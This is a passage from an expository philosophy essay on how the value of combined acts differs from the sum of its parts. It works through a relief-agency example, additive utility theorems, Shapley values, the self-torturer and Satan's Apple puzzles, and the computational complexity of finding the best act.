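T/(n − 1) − v(Wⱼ).

The value of Wᵢ is the sum of this expression over the n − 1 other outcomes. The first terms add up to T, and the second terms subtract the values of all the outcomes except Wᵢ. The sum is therefore T − (T − v(Wᵢ)) = v(Wᵢ). In Kant's case, T is 12 and the four denials are worth −2, 0, 2 and 4. Denying the other three outcomes gives the virtuous and happy outcome a value of 0 + 2 + 4 = 6.

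So the claim that value is additive over some parts or other does not restrict the values of outcomes. Brown concludes that additivity matters only where parts can exist on their own, like the quarters of a painting that could be cut up and hung separately. Elementary acts are parts of this kind, since an agent can do one of them and none of the others. Getting what one deserves is not a part of this kind, because an official who decides whether to make somebody happy can't add desert separately. Whether the happiness is deserved depends on the person who receives it. Redescription can make it clearer why a whole is good, but the agent still has to choose from its original list of acts, and those acts still interact.

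### A worked example

A landslide has damaged the road to a mountain village. A relief agency can repair the road (R), send medicine (M) and send food (F). While the road is closed, porters have to carry supplies over a pass, and much of the load never arrives. Once the road is open, trucks can bring everything. All the numbers are invented, and doing nothing is worth 0.

| Acts | Value | Sum of separate values | Difference |
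|---|---|---|---|
| R | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| M | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| F | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| R and M | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| R and F | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| M and F | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| R, M and F | 17 | 5 | 12 |

An agency that judges each act alone rejects the repair and sends both shipments. It expects a value of 3 + 4 = 7 but gets 5, while the best complex act is worth 17.

The interaction terms show where the differences come from. The term for a single act is the act's own value. The term for a larger combination S is what remains of v(S) after one subtracts the terms of every smaller combination inside it:

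m(RM) = 9 − (−2) − 3 = 8

m(RF) = 10 − (−2) − 4 = 8

m(MF) = 5 − 3 − 4 = −2

m(RMF) = 17 − (−2 + 3 + 4) − (8 + 8 − 2) = −2

The two 8s are the extra good that each shipment does when it can go by truck. The −2 for medicine and food reflects overlap between the people they help, since some villagers would survive with either one. The three-way term of −2 reflects the growth in that overlap when the road is open. Medicine then adds 11 to the repair and food adds 12, but the two together add only 19, so the overlap has grown from 2 to 4. It grows because trucks reach more people than porters do, including more of those whom either shipment alone would save.

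Every value function has exactly one set of such terms, and value is additive when all the terms for two or more acts are zero. Three acts have four of these terms and ten acts have 1,013, so in practice people assume that most of them are zero, often without checking.

The additive fallacy is easy to commit with these numbers. Suppose researchers repair roads to villages that receive no shipments and correctly find that each repair is worth −2. An agency that already sends both shipments would underestimate the repair's value by 14 if it relied on this finding, because the repair would raise its total from 5 to 17, a gain of 12.

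Adding the values of overlapping combinations is also a mistake. The sum of the values of "repair and medicine" and "repair and food" counts the repair twice. Brown shows that if the value of a conjunction were always the sum of the values of its members, everything would be worth 0. Doing X and X is the same as doing X, so v(X) would equal 2v(X).

### Doing the same acts in another order

The table covers the case where the repair comes first. If the agency sends the medicine before it repairs the road, porters carry the medicine and the road opens too late to help. The result is 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 9. In this order the two acts are worth the sum of their separate values, so the interaction is 0 instead of 8.

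So "repair and medicine" has no single value until someone fixes the order. One solution, used in the table, is to let v(S) be the value of the acts in S when the agent does them in the best order. Another is to list "send medicine by porter now" and "send medicine by truck later" as different elementary acts. This is more exact, but it lengthens the list and adds acts that the agency can perform only after others.

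### When a sum can represent preferences

Economists and psychologists have worked out when addition is safe, starting from an agent's preferences instead of a given value function. Describe each option by its level on each of n factors, such as how much medicine and how much food the agency sends and how much of the road it repairs. A sum represents the agent's preferences if each factor i has a function vᵢ such that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the total

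v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

is higher for the first. Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, gave conditions under which such functions exist. One of the three situations Debreu studied there was choice from a set of actions with independent factors. In plain terms, the conditions for three or more factors are these:

- The agent can rank all options consistently, and every level of one factor can occur with every level of the others.
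- If two options have the same levels on some factors, changing those shared levels never changes which of the two the agent prefers. This is the *independence condition*.
- At least three of the factors make a difference to the ranking.
- Each factor varies without gaps, and preferences do not jump when an option changes very slightly.

The functions are then unique apart from the choice of a unit and zero points. David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky developed an algebraic version in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). It replaces the last condition mainly with *restricted solvability*, which requires that if one level of a factor makes an option better than some target and another level makes it worse, some level makes it exactly as good as the target. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, generalised Debreu's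 theorem but argued that the algebraic approach is better.

Acts can violate every one of these conditions. The road repair violates independence, because the agency prefers not to repair the road when it sends nothing (0 against −2) but prefers to repair it when it sends both shipments (17 against 5). No choice of scale can turn these values into sums, because the repair would need a value that is both negative and positive.

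Medicine and food also interact, but less seriously. With the road closed, delivering nothing is worth 0, medicine alone 3, food alone 4, and both 5. Adding the separate values would give 7 for both, which is wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged. An agency that knows the outcome of each combination could use the sum and still choose correctly, but under risk it could choose wrongly. Suppose it can either deliver the medicine for certain, or take a 50% chance of delivering both shipments and otherwise deliver nothing. The gamble is worth 2.5, which is less than 3, but adding the separate values would put it at 3.5. Ranking the combinations correctly by a sum is therefore a weaker condition than additive value.

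The first condition fails whenever acts exclude or require one another. The agency may not have the money for all three acts, and a truck cannot leave before the road is open. Some combinations are then impossible, so the theorem does not apply as it stands, even if the remaining acts do not interact.

Gaps are also common because many acts are all or nothing, such as building a bridge, which can't carry trucks when only half built. In a comment on Schwarz's post, a reader named Robbie describes how restricted solvability can fail even when the underlying quantity is continuous. If the happiness of deserving people always matters more than that of undeserving people, the possible values can fall into two separate ranges with nothing between them. He suggests filling the gaps by embedding the structure in a larger one. For acts, the agent would then have to rank options that nobody can carry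 out, such as opening 37% of a bridge. It could do so, but its rankings would be poor evidence about the acts it can actually do.

With only two factors, independence is not enough. Suppose the agency decides how many trucks and how many nurses to send, and its ranking follows these numbers:

| | No nurses | 1 nurse | 2 nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trucks | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 truck | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 trucks | 4 | 7 | 9 |

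More trucks are better however many nurses go, and more nurses are better however many trucks go, so independence holds. But suppose a sum represented the ranking, with values t₀, t₁, t₂ for trucks and n₀, n₁, n₂ for nurses. One nurse without trucks beats one truck without nurses, so t₀ + n₁ > t₁ + n₀. One truck with two nurses beats two trucks with one nurse, so t₁ + n₂ > t₂ + n₁. Adding the inequalities and cancelling gives t₀ + n₂ > t₂ + n₀, which means that two nurses without trucks should beat two trucks without nurses. But the table has 3 for the first and 4 for the second, so no sum can represent the agency's preferences, even though it always prefers more trucks and more nurses.

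### How much credit each act gets

When acts interact, how much of the result each one produced is also unclear. The repair adds −2 if we count it first (the total goes from 0 to −2), 6 if we count it second, after either shipment, and 12 if we count it last (the total goes from 5 to 17). Only the order of counting changes, since the agency always opens the road before any truck leaves.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is an act's average contribution over all such orders. There are six ways to order three acts. The repair comes first in two of them, second in two and last in two:

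(−2 − 2 + 6 + 6 + 12 + 12) / 6 = 32/6 = 16/3

The same calculation gives 16/3 for medicine and 19/3 for food, and the three shares add up to 17. The shares also follow from the interaction terms, because the Shapley value splits each term equally among the acts involved. For the repair, this gives −2 + 8/2 + 8/2 − 2/3 = 16/3.

Shapley devised the rule for dividing a group's gains among its members and proved that it is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares must add up to the total, members who always contribute the same must get the same, a member who never contributes anything must get nothing, and a member's share in two games combined must equal the sum of its shares in each. These conditions are reasonable when people are dividing money, but an act such as a road repair isn't owed a fair share, and an agent deciding what to do needs different information.

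If the agency has to drop one of the three acts, it matters whether it drops the repair or the medicine, even though their Shapley values are equal. It still achieves 10 without the medicine, the best it can do with two acts, but only 5 without the repair, the worst it can do with two. The Shapley values don't reflect this difference because they average over situations that the agency is not in, including the one where it repairs a road that nobody uses.

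If three separate organisations were responsible for the three acts, each might report the difference it made given what the others did. The repairers would claim 12, the medical charity 7 and the food charity 8. Each claim is correct, but they add up to 27 and the whole operation was worth 17, so a donor who added them up would count some of the good more than once. A donor deciding whether to pay for the repair should ask what the other organisations will do. The repair is worth 12 if both shipments will go ahead regardless, and −2 if neither will. Professor Procrastinate has the same problem, except that the value of his act depends on what his later self will do.

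Moore would not have assigned the repair any extra value. He thought that having value merely as a part means having no value at all, only belonging to something that has it. This view is strict, but it avoids counting the same value twice.

### Risk

Uncertainty alone does not stop values from adding up. If two projects produce separate benefits that add together, the expected value of doing both is the sum of their expected values, whether or not the projects tend to succeed together. This is because the total is the sum of the two benefits in every possible outcome, and weighting the outcomes by their probabilities preserves that.

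For example, suppose two projects each have a 50% chance of producing a separate benefit of 10. If their outcomes are independent, there is a 25% chance of a total of 20, a 50% chance of 10 and a 25% chance of nothing. If their outcomes are perfectly correlated, there is a 50% chance of 20 and a 50% chance of nothing. The expected total benefit is 10 in both cases.

It is different when both projects aim at the same benefit. Suppose a village needs one working well, which is worth 10, and each of two drilling teams has a 50% chance of reaching water. Each team alone is worth 5. The expected value of sending both is 10 times the chance that at least one succeeds:

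10 × (0.5 + 0.5 − the chance that both succeed).

If the teams succeed or fail independently, both succeed 25% of the time, and the pair is worth 7.5. If success depends only on whether there is water under the village, they succeed or fail together, and the pair is worth 5, so the second team adds nothing. The pair would be worth the full 10 only if each team succeeded exactly when the other failed, for example because there is water on one side of the village but nobody knows which. An agent that knows only each team's success rate can't tell these cases apart.

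Correlation helps when the agent needs both successes. The village might need a pump and a generator, neither of which is any use alone. If each has a 50% chance of arriving and the two together are worth 10, the expected value is 2.5 if their arrivals are independent and 5 if both travel on the same truck. Sending them separately therefore halves the expected value, although it would be sensible for two spare pumps.

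Diminishing returns can make correlation matter even when the benefits are separate. Suppose that in the earlier example a first benefit of 10 is worth 10, but a second adds only 5. Two independent projects are then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 15 = 8.75 together, while two perfectly correlated ones are worth 0.5 × 15 = 7.5.

The road repair may fail too. Suppose it succeeds with probability p, and the agency must commit to all three acts in advance. If the repair succeeds, the agency gets 17. If it fails, the porters carry both shipments and the agency loses the cost of the work, which gives 5 − 2 = 3. The expected value is 17p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 14p. Without the repair the agency gets 5, so it should attempt the repair if p is greater than 1/7.

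## Series in which each act is an improvement and the whole is not

An agent that values each act in light of the acts before it will not give a patient the second of two drugs that are lethal together. But philosophers have invented long series in which every act improves on the situation that the earlier acts produced, and the last situation still seems much worse than the first. If every act is an improvement, the last situation should be better than the first.

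### The self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he can leave the dial alone or advance it by one setting, and each advance earns him $10,000. He can never turn it back. Each week starts with a trial period in which he can compare any settings, and he can't feel the difference between neighbouring ones because the current rises so little. But he can feel the difference between settings that are far apart, and at 1,000 he would gladly return all $10 million to have the device switched off. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) adds that the pain need not be intense at any given moment for this to be true, since it will last for the rest of his life.

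Four premises generate the puzzle:

1. Neighbouring settings feel the same.
2. If two settings feel the same, the one that comes with $10,000 more is better for him.
3. Setting 0 with no money is better for him than setting 1,000 with $10 million.
4. If one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

The first two premises imply that each setting is better than the one below it. Applying the fourth premise repeatedly then leads to the conclusion that 1,000 is better than 0, which contradicts the third. Someone who drops the fourth premise avoids the contradiction but has cyclic preferences: 1 over 0, 2 over 1, and so on up to 1,000 over 999, and 0 over 1,000.

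Duncan MacIntosh accepted that these preferences form a cycle and argued that a person who has them can still choose rationally by following each one as it comes up. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that the self-torturer also has a view about the series as a whole. If he had to pick one setting from the whole dial, he would never pick the last, yet he reaches it by following his separate preferences.

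### Whether one step goes too far

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, deny the first premise. As Tenenbaum and Raffman explain their argument, the self-torturer could try the settings many times in different orders and describe each with phrases such as "slightly painful" or "moderately painful". He will describe settings 0 and 1,000 differently, so how often he uses each description must change between some adjacent settings. He might call one setting moderately painful 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. That is evidence that the second hurts slightly more, even if he can't tell them apart in a single comparison. At some point the extra money will no longer make up for the extra pain he should expect, and he should stop there.

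If every setting n has a single value v(n), there must be such a point. The change in value from 0 to 1,000 is the sum of the changes over the thousand steps, and a sum can't be negative unless at least one of its terms is. For example, let each payment be worth 1 and let the pain at setting n cost n²/500. Then

v(n) = n − n²/500.

The best setting is 250, which is worth 125, and setting 1,000 is worth −1,000. The step from 250 to 251 loses 0.002, and the step from 999 to 1,000 loses almost 3.

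Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that this kind of answer covers every version of the puzzle. In one version, each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer and gives the same pleasure. The smoker faces the same trade-off every time, so there is no tipping point, and the standard theory of rational choice seems to allow only smoking always or smoking never. They think it can be rational to smoke a few cigarettes and then quit. But this version contains no series of improvements that ends badly, at least for someone who ranks options by expected value, because if each cigarette is worth its risk, the expected value of the whole habit is positive too.

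Their better objection concerns a single choice. Barry has chronic back pain, and researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection that will make it worse by an amount he can't notice. They will make no further offers. Surely he may accept, however bad his back already is. They hold that the self-torturer must stop somewhere in the series but may take any one step if it is offered alone, a principle they call *non-segmentation*. But this conflicts with the claim that v(251) is lower than v(250), which implies that he should refuse that step even when it is the only one on offer.

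The strength of this objection depends on how far one trusts intuitions about tiny amounts. If the pain at 1,000 outweighs $10 million, then on average one step's worth of pain outweighs $10,000, whatever it feels like. Tenenbaum and Raffman avoid this conclusion by denying that pain and money combine into a single number for each setting.

### Judging the whole project

They say that the self-torturer has two *vague projects*, making enough money and leading a life relatively free of pain. A vague project takes many small acts, but no particular one of them is necessary. Someone who writes a book has to sit down and type on many occasions, but could have skipped any one of them to read another newspaper article. The writer never reaches a last chance to act. Someone buying milk on the way home can reach one, because if there are seven shops on the route and she has passed six, she has to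 stop at the seventh.

According to Tenenbaum and Raffman, a vague project requires the agent to do enough of the relevant acts, and permits her to do one even when something else would be better at that moment. The self-torturer must therefore stop at a setting that gives him an acceptable combination of pain and money, and may choose any such setting. If he goes all the way to 1,000, his conduct as a whole is irrational, although no single turn of the dial was. They call this *top-down irrationality*.

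This explains why knowledge of the series matters. A self-torturer with amnesia, who thinks each offer is the first and last, seems unlucky when he ends up in agony, whereas one who knew what was coming seems foolish. But Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman's case fails if vague projects are only instances of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) questions whether people have such projects. On that view, the self-torturer's interest in avoiding pain is graded rather than vague, because less pain is always better. An agent that wants the best can't settle for an acceptable setting if another acceptable setting is better.

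A more common solution is to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. Quinn thought a reasonable plan remains binding if it correctly anticipated all the facts. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what is irrational about planning to stop at 25 and then stopping at 26, when 26 is also acceptable and the self-torturer prefers it. White points out that a self-torturer who never made a plan breaks no rule about keeping plans, yet still goes wrong if he ends up at 1,000. White would judge him by the plans that would have been reasonable at the outset, whether or not he adopted one, so he can't excuse each turn by saying he never decided where to stop.

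### Harms too small to notice

The same structure appears when many people act together. Parfit (1984) imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that slightly increases the current running through every victim. Together they cause severe pain, but none of them makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, so each could say that his own act harmed nobody.

Parfit considered it a mistake to look only at the effects of a single act. Suppose X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither makes a difference, given what the other does, but both plainly act wrongly. Parfit concluded that an act that harms no one can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. To keep bystanders out of the set, he counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all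 acting differently. The victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but this rule excludes Astaire because X and Y are a smaller group that could have prevented the death.

In *Against the no-difference argument*, Elga (2023) argues against the torturers' excuse without relying on sets of acts or on what anyone can feel. Elga's version has one victim and a machine with levels from 0 to 1,000. The excuse needs two claims. One is that no level is worse for the victim than the one just below it. The other is that an act is permissible if it is guaranteed not to leave the victim worse off and nothing else is at stake.

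Suppose a fair draw picks a number from 1 to 1,000. With ticket A, the victim gets the level one below that number. With ticket B, he gets the level equal to it. Whatever the number, B puts him just one level higher than A, so by the two claims it is permissible to replace A with B. But both tickets give the same chance of every level from 1 to 999. They differ only in that B has a 1-in-1,000 chance of level 1,000 where A has the same chance of level 0. B is clearly worse for the victim, and it can't be permissible to give him the worse ticket when only his well-being is at stake. So at least one of the claims is false, and the excuse fails.

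The lottery is also a problem for the self-torturer's cyclic preferences. If he prefers every setting to the one below it, he should prefer the ticket that moves each result up by one. But this ticket only replaces a chance of setting 0 with an equal chance of setting 1,000, which he considers worse than setting 0.

The excuse is weaker still for someone who performs the whole set alone. The New Statesman (2025) describes a torturer who turns the switch on his own victim a thousand times, at ten-second intervals. In just under three hours he inflicts severe pain, though no single turn causes a noticeable change. He can't say that the rest was up to other people. He could have left the switch alone, and he can compare that option with turning it a thousand times without knowing which turn, if any, caused the harm.

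But an act can belong to a good set of acts and still not be worth doing. In one of Parfit's rescue cases, four people standing on a platform are enough to lift 100 trapped miners to safety, and a fifth person could save ten others elsewhere. If all five stand on the platform, each can claim to be part of a successful rescue, but the ten others die. Someone directing all five should compare the complete assignments. Five people on the platform save 100 people, while four there and one elsewhere save 110.

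### Satan's Apple

In the self-torturer's case, if each setting has a fixed value, some step must be a bad one. This need not hold when there are infinitely many steps. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004) describes a case in which Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many slices, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Eve may eat any slices she likes. If she eats finitely many, nothing bad happens, but if she eats infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden. She cares most about staying, and after that about eating as much apple as possible.

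Satan tells Eve to consider the slices one at a time. If she is going to take finitely many others, slice 1 gives her more apple and no penalty. If she is going to take infinitely many others, she will have to leave the Garden anyway, so she may as well have slice 1 too. The same is true of every other slice, so Eve takes them all and loses the Garden.

With invented numbers, let slice n be 1/2ⁿ of the apple, let the whole apple be worth 1, and let expulsion cost 100. For a set S of slices,

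v(S) = the sum of 1/2ⁿ over the slices in S, minus 100 if S is infinite.

Adding slice n always raises the value by 1/2ⁿ, whatever else is in the set. The first k slices are worth 1 − 1/2ᵏ, but all the slices together are worth 1 − 100 = −99. No single slice causes the loss, because it occurs only when she takes infinitely many. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes the general pattern as a series of choices whose limit is worth far less than the limit of their values.

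There is also no best set of slices. Eve can improve on any finite set by adding a slice, and on any infinite set by taking none at all instead.

Satan's reasoning is convincing because it works when the options are finite. Arntzenius and colleagues give the example of choosing an outfit. If the green trousers go better than any others with every possible combination of shoes, socks and shirt, the best outfit must include them, since swapping them in would improve any outfit without them. But this argument works only if there is a best outfit. Eve has no best set of slices, so it doesn't follow that she should take slice 1, even though taking it is better whatever else she does.

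What she should do instead depends on whether there is an upper limit to what she can gain. With the numbers above, ten slices give her 99.9% of the apple, and twenty bring her within a millionth of the whole. She can't reach the limit, but she can come as close to it as she likes. Suppose instead that God offers someone any finite lifespan she names, and every extra year is worth as much as the last. Then there is no limit to approach. Arntzenius and colleagues say that one can then only rank the answers, with two years better than one and three better than two, and that no answer is the right one.

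In another of their cases, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven for each day he first spends in Hell, and repeats the offer every evening. A day in Heaven is as good as a day in Hell is bad. If he stops after k days in Hell, his net gain is worth k days in Heaven, so it is always better to spend one more day in Hell before stopping. But if he always does so, he stays in Hell forever.

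### What binding changes

Eve might also decide about the slices in order, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. If she can irrevocably commit herself at the start to taking the first million slices and no more, she stays in the Garden with almost all of the apple. No commitment is the best, since committing to one more slice would always be slightly better, but many are excellent.

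If Eve can't bind herself, and is sure that her choice about one slice has no effect on her later choices, she can announce that she will stop after a million slices. But when slice 1,000,001 arrives, taking it is better than refusing it, whatever she does afterwards. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that reason then requires her to take every slice and lose the Garden. In their view, she suffers because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational. They compare her to an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one slice for her. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he does best for Eve by recommending slice 37, and the others reason the same way.

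The advice changes if Eve's choices do influence one another. If she believes that taking the first slice would lead her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. The influence has to be extremely reliable, because if she had even a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later slice by mistake, independently of the others, she would almost certainly end up taking infinitely many.

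Tenenbaum and Raffman think that a series of choices can be irrational even if each choice in it is rational. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this, because people face decisions one at a time and a verdict on the whole sequence would not motivate any single decision. They conclude that a rule which ruins only agents who can't bind themselves is not defective for that reason. Eve certainly does badly under such a rule, since she would have kept the Garden by following almost any rule that told her to stop. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) argues against their conclusion and shows that it has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory.

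### What evaluating the whole series cures

The self-torturer could reach 1,000 without having cyclical preferences. Suppose the formula v(n) = n − n²/500 correctly describes what he cares about, but at each of the thousand steps he mistakenly counts the increase in pain as zero because he can't feel it. He can avoid this mistake by using the weekly trials to evaluate whole outcomes. If he compares settings 0, 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500, which are far enough apart to feel different, he finds that they are worth 0, 80, 120, 120, 80 and 0. Stopping at 200 or 300 is worth only 5 less than stopping at the best setting, and he never has to detect the effect of a single step.

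If his preferences really do form a cycle, comparing all 1,001 settings at once will not give him a best one, because for each setting there is another he prefers. The comparison can still help him rule out settings he would never choose from the full range, such as 1,000, and pick one of the others. But he can have a best setting only if he revises at least one of his comparisons, for example by accepting that some unnoticeable step is not worth $10,000.

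Eve's preferences contain no cycle to revise, because the value function gives every set of slices one number. By evaluating whole sets, she can see that taking every slice is a disaster and that taking twenty is nearly as good as any set could be. She still can't find the best set, because none exists. If an agent has finitely many complex acts, each with a single value, at least one of them is best.

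## How many complex acts there are and how hard the best is to find

Even when a best complex act exists, finding it can take far longer than the agent has. Ten elementary acts give 1,023 combinations, not counting doing nothing. If the agent does each act at most once and the order matters, they give 9,864,100 sequences. An agent that needed a minute to judge each sequence would have to work day and night for almost 19 years to judge them all.

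### From single acts to plans of any length

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) sets out four problems, C1 to C4, that show where this growth comes from. In each, the agent can consult an oracle, a hypothetical device that gives the value of any option in one step, so the agent doesn't have to predict anything and only has to find the option with the highest value.

In C1 the agent picks one of n acts. It asks for the value of each and remembers the highest so far, which takes n questions. In C2 each act has several kinds of value, such as pleasure and fairness. If an act's total value is the sum of these, the agent asks one question per act for each kind of value, so ten acts with three kinds of value take 30 questions.

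In C3 the agent may do one act or two different ones. Ten acts give 55 options (10 single acts and 45 pairs), and n acts give n(n + 1)/2. If the order matters, each pair counts twice and the total is n², or 100 for ten acts. (Stenseke's figure for this case, n(n − 1), leaves out the single acts.) Either way, doubling the number of acts roughly quadruples the work, which a computer can easily handle.

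In C4 the agent may do any number of the n acts. Each act is either included or left out, so there are 2ⁿ combinations, or 2ⁿ − 1 without the empty one. If the order matters, the number of non-empty sequences is e × n! rounded down, minus 1, where e is about 2.718 and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

| Elementary acts | Up to two, any order | Up to two, order matters | Any number, any order | Any number, order matters |
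|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 16 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 55 | 100 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 210 | 400 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 30 | 465 | 900 | 1,073,741,823 | about 7.2 × 10³² |

Stenseke uses the example of a salad bar, where ingredients that taste good separately can taste awful together, like pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes. With 30 ingredients, a customer who can imagine one salad per second needs 34 years to consider every combination. At a billion salads per second, 50 ingredients take 13 days and 60 take about 37 years. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years for 60 ingredients, but that figure corresponds to about 90.) Faster machines don't help much, because a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more ingredients in the same time.

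The number of policies grows even faster than the number of plans. Suppose an agent has two possible acts at each of five steps and makes one yes-or-no observation between steps. There are 32 plans, but a policy must specify an act for the start, for each of the two answers to the first observation, for each of the four pairs of answers to the first two, and so on. That makes 31 situations, so there are 2³¹ policies, more than two billion.

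### Values without any pattern

A large number of options doesn't make the best one hard to find. When 30 acts have additive value and the agent can combine them freely, 30 judgements are enough. How many options the agent can safely skip depends on what it knows about the value function.

Suppose a safe has 30 switches and opens at only one setting of them, and the agent has no idea which. A setting's value is 1 if it opens the safe and 0 if it doesn't, and the agent can learn this only by trying it. Each failure rules out one setting and gives no hint about which of the others is right.

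The same argument applies to any value function v that can be arbitrary and that the agent can only query. Suppose the agent stops with one combination unexamined, which might be worth more than everything it has seen, or less. The agent has the same evidence in both cases, so it will give the same answer in both and be wrong in one of them. To be certain of finding the best combination, it must examine every one, whatever its method. An agent that tries the switch settings in random order will on average try about half of them before the safe opens.

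Few real choices are like this. The relief agency in the earlier example can work out much of the value of sending food along a repaired road from the number of trucks and the number of hungry people, so it doesn't have to try every combination of acts to learn what each combination is worth.

### Values with a short description

Knowing how the values arise may still not be enough to find the best act quickly. Suppose a foundation must spend exactly $1 million on grants or return all the money. Sixty applicants each ask for a fixed sum, and the foundation can pay each applicant in full or not at all. A selection of applicants is worth 1 if their sums add up to exactly $1 million and 0 otherwise. Sixty numbers and a target describe the value function completely, but there are 2⁶⁰ selections. Finding a selection worth 1 is an example of the *subset sum problem*, which no known method solves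 quickly for every list of numbers.

"Quickly" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, such as its square or cube. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. The question of whether the foundation can spend exactly $1 million is in NP, because a selection that totals $1 million proves that the answer is "yes", and a computer can quickly add up the amounts.

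Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Subset sum is NP-complete.

An agent that could quickly find the best complex act and evaluate it could also quickly tell whether any available complex act is worth at least 100. Finding the best act is therefore at least as hard as answering that yes-or-no question. A single complex act worth 100 proves that the answer is yes, but it doesn't prove that no other act is worth more.

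Stenseke calls the salad problem NP-hard because it is a version of subset sum, but this combines two difficulties. The problem may be NP-hard if tastes follow from a short rule, and it would then become easy if P equaled NP. If each salad's taste is arbitrary and the customer can only sample, P equaling NP would not help, because there is no rule to reason from.

### Long plans and hidden facts

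*PSPACE* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, however long the computation takes. Because a computer can reuse its memory, it needs only 60 binary digits to step through all 2⁶⁰ of the foundation's selections. PSPACE therefore includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe that it also includes harder problems. The hardest problems in PSPACE are called *PSPACE-complete*.

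As Stenseke notes, Tom Bylander showed in the early 1990s that many planning tasks are PSPACE-complete. Planning here means finding a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Unlike in C4, the agent may repeat actions, so even the shortest plan can be extremely long.

An agent faces a row of 30 switches, all off. It can flip the first switch at any time. It can flip any other switch only when the one just before it is on and all those before that are off. The goal is to have only the last switch on. With two switches, the agent flips the first, then the second, then the first again. Each extra switch doubles the number of flips and adds one, so 30 switches need 1,073,741,823 flips. The puzzle can be described in a few sentences, but writing out its solution at one flip per second would take 34 years. Because a plan can be that long, it isn't always a quickly checkable proof that the goal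 is reachable, so planning isn't obviously in NP.

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete for an agent that acts for a limited number of steps and can observe only part of its situation. The policy determines the agent's act at each step, and the best act can depend on everything the agent has observed so far. Stenseke reports that if there is no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can find the best policy in every case, even given unlimited time.

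In 1994 the same two mathematicians studied a problem that Stenseke illustrates with a kindergarten. The manager has fewer babysitters than children. A babysitter who attends to a child learns where the child is and what mood it is in, while the unwatched children get up to mischief. Finding the best way to assign the babysitters over time is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, even when nothing happens by chance, and so is finding out whether the best possible reward is above zero. A fast method that guaranteed even 1% of the best reward would show whether that reward was above zero, so no such method exists unless every problem in PSPACE can be solved fast.

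Prediction adds a further difficulty, which the oracle in C1 to C4 removes. A common tool for prediction is the *Bayesian network*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes. Calculating the exact probability of an event in such a network is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating it to a guaranteed accuracy. Exact calculation is easy for some networks. If n events form a chain in which each depends directly only on the one before, and each has d possible results, the number of steps grows as n × d². Twenty events with ten possible results each take about 2,000 steps, although there are 10²⁰ possible histories.

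### Whether rules are easier to follow

Results like these suggest that an agent could save effort by following moral rules instead of comparing outcomes. Stenseke describes an ideal case in which the agent has stored the right act for every situation. Looking up that act takes the same short time however many acts are available.

An earlier analysis ranked the theories differently. *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (Reynolds, 2005) defines a condition for an action to satisfy under hedonism, consequentialism and deontology, the view that morality consists of duties. It then analyses how long each condition takes to meet. Hedonism was the least complex, and the other two were equally complex. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, report that both take exponential time in the worst case. They say this conflicts with the results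 of Lindner and colleagues, who found that an agent can check a plan against certain duties in time proportional to the plan's length, while the utilitarian check is PSPACE-complete.

The results from Reynolds and from Lindner and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different tasks. Reynolds analyses what it takes to satisfy a moral theory when evaluating actions, while Lindner and colleagues start with a finished plan. If a duty forbids certain kinds of act, and every act in the plan is already labelled as forbidden or not, the agent only has to read the labels. A utilitarian has to compare the plan's result with every state the agent could have reached. But a duty can also refer to outcomes, as a duty not to cause harm does. Lindner and colleagues place principles about avoiding harm between these two extremes of difficulty.

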